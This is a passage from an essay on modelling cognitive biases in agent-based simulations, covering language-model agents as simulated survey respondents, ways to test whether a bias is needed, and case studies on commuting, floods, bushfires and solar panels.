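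Interviews have given better results. eWeek's *AI Simulation Replicates Human Behavior With 85% Accuracy Across 1,000 Individuals* describes agents built from two-hour interviews. The 85% means that the agents matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have got 68% right.

A later test, HugAgent, measured how well agents can predict a person's answers in a new situation. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) reports that the best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted 69% of the answers of 54 interviewed people, who matched their own earlier answers 86% of the time. Interviews raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 63%, but longer interviews didn't reliably help more. On health care questions, GPT-4o correctly predicted the direction of a change of mind 89% of the time, but whether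 someone would change their mind at all only 49% of the time. That is a serious weakness for simulating habit or confirmation bias, which mainly affect whether people change.

### Groups that differ too much or too little

A modeller may not need exact copies of individuals if the agents vary as people do. But in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a test of ten language models, agents' answers clustered around two opposite positions where people's answers formed a single cluster. The Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

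Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer would have been for every group. This can happen when a model exaggerates the differences between groups. Suppose, for example, that 60% of poorer commuters and 40% of richer ones take the bus. Giving both groups the average of 50% is wrong by 10 points for each. A model that answers 80% and 30% ranks the groups correctly but is wrong by 20 and 10 points.

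Too little variety within groups also affects forecasts. Uniform agents may all switch from driving to walking at once, as in the town where everyone misjudged walking times equally. The modeller may not notice the problem, because the names, jobs and hobbies in the profiles make the agents look varied.

### Training on human choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to make a language model more human by training it further on the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, released in 2025, predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing psychological models did. It could also predict choices in some tasks whose story or structure the researchers had changed.

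In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) doubt that language models respond to unfamiliar material as people do. They slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that the models' ratings then matched people's less well, though the size of the drop varied between models.

The disagreement is narrower than it first seems. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's developers and others don't propose to replace all human participants. Those researchers claim only that language models can stand in for people in some studies, at least when only the average response matters. Schröder and colleagues have become more moderate too. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, while the current version advises researchers to check whether the model's responses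 match people's in their own experiment.

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* warns against treating a match between a model's answers and people's answers as an explanation, an objection that would apply even if Centaur predicted every choice correctly. A city doesn't need an explanation if it only wants to know how many people will use a bus line. But if it has to decide between advertising the line and making it more punctual, it needs to know why people don't use it.

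### Checking a formula and checking a sentence

Coded biases are easier to check than prompted ones. We could find flaws in the bushfire rules by hand, even though nobody had run them. To find similar flaws in a prompted agent, a modeller would have to send it a series of warnings many times, then repeat the test for every language model she might use.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, show how much work this can take. They added one-sentence rules to agents' profiles, one at a time, and compared each simulation with an otherwise identical one without the rule. Of the 23 rules, 12 clearly had the predicted effect. But different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality could push the result in opposite directions, and moving a sentence to another place in the profile could change its effect. They needed hundreds of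 combinations of language models and wordings to get stable conclusions about five rules. A bias represented by a number, such as a multiplier of 1.3 on travel time, avoids this sensitivity to wording.

The newest language models named in these studies are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Later models may simulate people better, but GPT-5 was less like people than GPT-4.1 in the status quo experiment, and larger models weren't reliably better in *HumanStudy-Bench*. Modellers also have to repeat the checks for each new model, while a formula stays the same until they change it.

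Language models may be more useful for the smaller job of estimating a formula's inputs. The formula for reactance requires a number for how threatening a message is, which a modeller has no obvious way to calculate from a poster's text. She could ask a language model to rate a few hundred posters, compare some of the ratings with people's, and put the results into the formula. If the forecast then failed, she could check the ratings and the formula separately.

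## How to tell whether a simulation needs a given bias

A forecast can fail because the formula includes a bias that people don't have or omits one that they do. It can also succeed for the wrong reason, when an invented bias compensates for something else the modeller forgot. The table compares simulations of commuting, learning, vaccination, fire and flooding.

| Model | Source of the biases | Where they enter | What the team checked the result against |
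|---|---|---|---|
| GAMA commuting simulator | Interviews and reading | Perceived values | Mode shares from the survey that supplied the ratings |
| NetLogo commuting simulator | Survey, research on habit | Options considered, perceived values | No outside data |
| Group learning (Gabriel and O'Connor) | Experiments | Updating of beliefs | The same groups without the bias |
| Vaccination (Voinson and colleagues) | Experiments | Weight of remembered harm | A version without the bias |
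| Bushfire rules (Arnaud and colleagues) | Testimony | Updating of beliefs | Nothing, as the team had not run them |
| Bushfire simulation (Adam and Gaudou) | Testimony | Perceived danger and ability | Deaths in the fires used for calibration |
| Floods in Rotterdam (Haer and colleagues) | Theory, laboratory experiments | Weight of probabilities, risk perception | Other decision rules |
| Floods in Miami (Taberna and colleagues) | Theory, survey | Decision rule | Rational households |
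| House prices (Mutlu and Filatova) | Assumptions about their strength | Buyers' beliefs about floods | Real sales |
| Route choice (Han and colleagues) | Language model and written profiles | Prompt | An earlier experiment with people |

None of these checks involves the effect of a real policy. Four of them only compare a model with another version of itself, which shows what the bias does in the model but not whether people have it. Mutlu and Filatova's test is harder because it uses real sales, but better flood defences could also explain the prices.

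### When a bias changes the total

A bias can be real and still make no difference to the number of drivers in a simulation. Suppose 1,000 agents choose between a car and a bicycle, and each drives if the car scores higher. If the car's score minus the bicycle's is spread evenly from −2 to 2 across the agents, 500 of them drive.

Now suppose every agent overrates the car by 0.3. The agents whose gap was between −0.3 and 0 switch to the car. That range covers 0.3 of a total width of 4, so it contains 0.3/4 × 1,000 = 75 agents, and 575 now drive. The other 925 have the same bias but travel as before. If the gaps ran from −20 to 20, only seven or eight agents would switch.

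Random errors have much less effect on the total number of drivers. If half the agents overrate the car by 0.3 and the other half underrate it by 0.3, about 37 switch to the car and about as many switch to the bicycle. In a single run, the total would typically differ from 500 by about six. A modeller can ignore such errors if she needs only the total, but not if she wants to know which agents drive.

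The errors cancel because as many agents have a preference just above zero as just below it. If all 1,000 preferred the car by 0.2, the same random errors would make about 500 of them choose bicycles, while a shared bias towards the car would not change any choices.

Anna's flood barrier shows the same thing for a single household. At €500 a year, she bought it under prospect theory but not under expected utility, while at €200 she would have bought it under either. A modeller can therefore run a simulation without a bias before measuring it, and count the agents who are close to switching their decision. If there are very few, the bias can't change the total much.

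### Evidence from the same setting

If many agents are close to switching, the modeller needs evidence of how common and how large the bias is among people making this kind of choice. Dutch drivers who ruled out public transport overestimated its travel time by about 70%, but passengers in Amsterdam overestimated their own time on board by only 11%. Giving regular passengers the drivers' error would make their bias far too strong.

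How firmly people hold their opinions may also matter. *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning* (Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff, 2025) proposes that people distort new information more when their beliefs are stronger. Some studies support this, but they measure strength in different ways, such as how extreme a belief is or how confident people are in it. If the proposal is right, experiments with committed supporters and opponents of the death penalty will show more confirmation bias than people have when they judge a bus timetable.

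### Switching the bias off

The next test is to run the simulation with and without the bias. Nguyen and Schumann, in *An Exploratory Comparison of Behavioural Determinants in Mobility Modal Choices*, ran several such comparisons with a model of Swiss households' travel. The model follows a psychological theory by Triandis, in which behaviour depends on intention, habit and conditions that make an action easier or harder. Intention depends on attitude (here price and travel time), social factors and enjoyment. To switch a factor off, Nguyen and Schumann set its weight to zero.

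They conclude that habit encourages people to use public transport, walk or cycle, because households that relied on habit alone drove less than those in the full model. But their results also allow a different comparison.

| Factors switched on | Car travel (billion kilometres a year) |
|---|---|
| All | 73.1 |
| All except habit | 67.8 |
| Habit only | 50.9 |

Removing habit from the full model reduces car travel by 5.3 billion kilometres, so habit increases car travel when combined with the other factors. The run with habit alone leaves out enjoyment, which strongly favours the car in this model. Ties may also affect that run, because agents choose at random between options with equal scores, and ties are more likely when only one factor counts. To find out whether a model needs a bias, a modeller should remove it from the full model.

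Removing one bias at a time from a simulation with ten biases means comparing 11 versions, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. But it can miss biases that have the same effect. If either overestimating cycling times or overlooking the car's faults is enough to keep people driving, removing one at a time will make both look unnecessary.

Nguyen and Schumann left the other weights unchanged when they removed a factor. This is a reasonable way to measure the factor's influence, but it would be an unfair test of which version fits better, because the remaining weights were meant to be used with the missing one. The modeller should recalibrate each version before comparing how well they fit.

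Liu and colleagues take two further precautions with their language-model agents that would be useful in other simulations. Before adding a rule, they check that the outcome can still rise or fall. If 98% of agents already drive, a bias towards the car can hardly increase the number. They also examine what the agents did to see why a rule had an effect. In a simulation where cooperation was supposed to spread from one agent to another, some rules changed contributions in the first round, before agents had seen what their partners did, so imitation couldn't have caused the change.

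### Rival explanations

When a bias improves the fit, another explanation may improve it just as much. Suppose a traffic count finds that 575 of the 1,000 people drive. Everyone could be overrating the car by 0.3, or 150 people chosen at random could be unable to cycle or be driving out of habit. Half of those 150 would have driven anyway, so the second explanation also raises the number of drivers from 500 to 575.

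The table shows the number of drivers after each of three policies, assuming that accurate information removes the bias, cycle lanes add 0.5 to the bicycle's score, and a month without cars breaks habits but doesn't change opinions.

| Why 575 people drive | Accurate information | New cycle lanes | A month without cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone overrates the car | 500 | 450 | 575 |
| 150 people can't cycle | 575 | 469 | 575 |
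| 150 people drive out of habit | 575 | 469 | 500 |

Cycle lanes would be a poor test. A count of about 470 drivers could mean that the lanes added 0.5 to the bicycle's score and 150 people can't cycle, or that they added only 0.42 and everyone overrates the car. Information and a month without cars separate these two explanations much better.

Constraints are often the easiest alternative explanation to check, because a researcher can ask people whether they own a bicycle or have a bus stop nearby. But a simulation can omit them, as the GAMA simulator did with access to a car. A modeller who leaves out a constraint may then add a bias to correct an error that has nothing to do with psychology.

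### Predicting a new policy

The hardest test is to predict the effect of a policy that was not used to calibrate the model. The modeller should write down what the model predicts with and without the bias before she sees the result. Setting aside some existing data is less convincing, since she may keep adjusting the model until it fits those data too, which makes them part of the calibration.

Dunkirk's free buses could still test the SWITCH simulators if the team fixed all the behavioural parameters before looking at what happened there. The version with biases should come closer to the result than a recalibrated version without them, and the gap should exceed the variation between repeated runs of the same version. One success could still be luck, so a model that also predicted what happened in Strasbourg would be more convincing.

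### One theory, three programs

A test of a bias may also give different answers depending on how the modeller programs the rest of the decision. Muelder and Filatova (2018), in *One Theory*, simulated 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen deciding whether to install solar panels. They programmed three versions of the theory of planned behaviour, which explains actions by people's attitudes, social norms and sense of control. Two versions were adapted from earlier models, and all three used the same local data.

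- **Chance hurdle:** a household first has to pass an affordability check that depends partly on luck. It then installs panels if they score higher than doing nothing.
- **Single score:** affordability is one part of the panels' overall score.
- **Payback check:** the program compares a household's income with how quickly the panels pay for themselves. The panels' overall score must also exceed a fixed threshold.

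Muelder and Filatova then let about 55% of households over- or underestimate how quickly the panels would pay for themselves. The table shows the share of homes with panels after 15 years.

| Version | All households judge the payback correctly | Many households misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance hurdle | 91% | 91% |
| Single score | 75% | 77% |
| Payback check | 58% | 98% |

A modeller who tested only the first two versions would conclude that she could leave out the misjudgement, but one who tested the version with the payback check would think it essential. Accurate information makes almost no difference in the first two versions but greatly reduces the number of solar panels in the version with the payback check, so the versions also lead to different advice. Muelder and Filatova did not test which version is closest to real households.

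The errors probably don't cancel out because households draw new ones every half year and rarely reverse an installation. Suppose 1,000 households have gaps between −2 and 2 in favour of solar panels, and each makes a random error of 0.3 in either direction. Without errors, 500 install panels. With errors, a household just below zero installs them for good the first time its error is optimistic. A household just above zero that is too pessimistic can reconsider six months later. After five draws about 570 have panels, nearly as many as if everyone had been too optimistic. The chance hurdle gives households repeated opportunities even without errors, which may be why errors add so little there.

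Smaller decisions also affected the result. With the payback check, it ranged from 82% to 98% depending only on how the errors were distributed around the same average. When Muelder and Filatova treated poor information as the cost of searching for facts instead of as an error, the result could be as low as 60%.

They sort such differences into four kinds: the factors in the decision, how the program represents each factor, the structure of the decision, and the distribution of the data. This is a useful checklist for travel-time overestimation. A modeller has to decide whether to include the bias, whether to write it as a multiplier or as extra minutes, whether it lowers a mode's score or rules the mode out, and how much it varies between people. If the bias matters under one set of choices, she should try at least one other set before trusting the result.

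Modellers who choose a well-known theory still have to make these decisions. *Formalizing the Theory of Planned Behavior in Agent-Based Models, Literature review* (2024) found that modellers code this theory differently depending on their research questions and data. Muelder and Filatova cite work by Schlüter and others on matching theories to research problems, but also want a shared library of tested programs for each theory. A library would make the differences easier to see, but modellers would still need behavioural data to choose between the programs.

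### Seventeen biases and one process

A modeller may be able to shorten her list of biases before testing any of them. *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* (Oeberst and Imhoff, 2023) proposes that 17 biases, which psychologists have mostly studied separately, come from confirmation bias applied to six general beliefs. The paper uses "confirmation bias" in a broad sense that also covers what people notice and remember.

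One of the six beliefs is "I make correct assessments of the world". A person who holds it will tend to think that news reports she disagrees with are slanted (hostile media bias) and that other people are biased but she isn't (the bias blind spot). Another belief, that one's own experience is a reasonable guide to other people's, leads her to overestimate how many people share her opinions.

Oeberst and Imhoff distinguish this from Bayesian updating. Two people who follow Bayes' rule can still disagree after reading the same study because they started with different beliefs, but they don't process the study itself in a biased way. In the bias Oeberst and Imhoff describe, people's beliefs also affect how good they think the study is, as in the death penalty experiment.

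Asking people to look for arguments against their own view reduces confirmation bias, anchoring and hindsight bias, while telling them to avoid bias often fails. This shared remedy is part of the case that the biases come from a common process. But a shared remedy doesn't prove a shared cause, since one painkiller can relieve both a headache and a sprained ankle. The evidence would be stronger if questioning just one of the six beliefs reduced all the biases that depend on it and did not affect the others.

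Another objection is that people who are prone to one bias aren't necessarily prone to others. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* found no correlations between anchoring, framing, the certainty effect (a disproportionate preference for sure outcomes) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). This counts against a single cause for all biases, but only outcome bias is among Oeberst and Imhoff's 17 biases, so the study didn't compare any two from their list.

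In 2023, Simon and Read proposed a rival way of merging biases, in which people adjust both their beliefs and their reading of the evidence until the two fit together. Oeberst and colleagues now regard their own process as a special case of this, most likely when a belief is strong or when nothing clearly contradicts it. They know of no research that tests their specific predictions about weaker beliefs.

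*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* divides biases into two groups. People who give too much weight to what they already believe show anchoring, confirmation bias and status quo bias, while those who give too much weight to new evidence show availability effects and neglect base rates, as in the cab problem. A modeller could represent both groups by setting the weight w in the belief-updating rule too low for one and too high for the other.

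An experiment that gives people balanced information could help a modeller decide whether a simulation needs a bias towards welcome opinions. Suppose Lena drives, so she welcomes low ratings of cycling. She rates the bicycle's speed at 4, then hears one person rate it 6 and another rate it 2. If she moves 10% of the way towards each opinion, her rating rises to 4.2 and returns to about 4. If she moves 10% of the way towards the unwelcome 6 but 50% towards the welcome 2, she ends at 3.1. Only the second rule noticeably lowers her rating after she hears both sides.

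Oeberst and Imhoff's list would not have helped the commuting and flood modellers much, because it leaves out reactance, travel-time overestimation, misjudged probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics. But a modeller could apply the same idea to a more specific belief, such as "I chose the best way to get to work". That belief and confirmation bias together might replace separate rules for confirmation bias, choice-supportive bias and halo bias. She would then need two numbers instead of six, one for the strength of the bias and one for the share of people who have it.

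If the merged rule is right, a new driver should start to think worse of the bicycle only when she comes across information that she can interpret unfavourably. If her rating drops without any such information, the modeller needs a separate rule for choice-supportive bias. Oeberst and colleagues report that people treat information with more bias after a decision than before it, which fits the merged rule but doesn't exclude a separate one.

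*A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* uses a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of how the mind works. Biases arise as the model performs a particular task, rather than being chosen from a list beforehand. The errors can then change with the situation, as they do when people judge distance by sharpness, but the modeller must defend many more assumptions than with a single multiplier.

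### Starting simple or starting with the evidence

Modellers also disagree about whether to include a bias from the start or only once it is shown to be needed. Axelrod (2005), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, defends the rule "keep it simple, stupid". He argues that researchers and their readers have limited cognitive ability, so they need to understand everything that went into a model when it gives a surprising result. A simple model is also easier for others to reproduce. His example is Schelling's model of segregation, in which families move only if more than a third of their neighbours are of a different type.

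Other modellers reply with the slogan "keep it descriptive, stupid". They start with everything the evidence suggests, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplify only when the model and the evidence justify it. Edmonds (2023) argues in *The inevitable "layering" of models to extend the reach of our understanding* that we can't assume an adequate simple model always exists. Some phenomena may require models that nobody fully understands.

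The bushfire rules leave out people's attachment to their homes and families, which shows the risk of choosing what to include by how easy it is to program. A descriptive modeller would have kept this attachment, but would then have had to decide from only a few statements how strongly each resident was attached to a house or a parent.

The disagreement is partly about what models are for. Axelrod accepts that a simulation may need complicated assumptions if it is meant to predict interest rates or train a supertanker crew. By that standard, Gabriel and O'Connor were right to keep their groups simple, because they wanted to show that confirmation bias could help a group learn. A fire service that wants to know how many cars will be on a road has more reason to include families who refuse to separate.

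Adding parts to a simple model and removing parts from a full one may produce different traffic forecasting models that fit equally well. A modeller who starts with habit alone can reproduce the 575 drivers and will see no reason to add a bias. If she starts with habit, bias and constraints instead, she can remove any two and recalibrate the third, so the order in which she tries them may decide which one remains. In either case, she would learn more by giving people accurate travel times and counting the drivers again.
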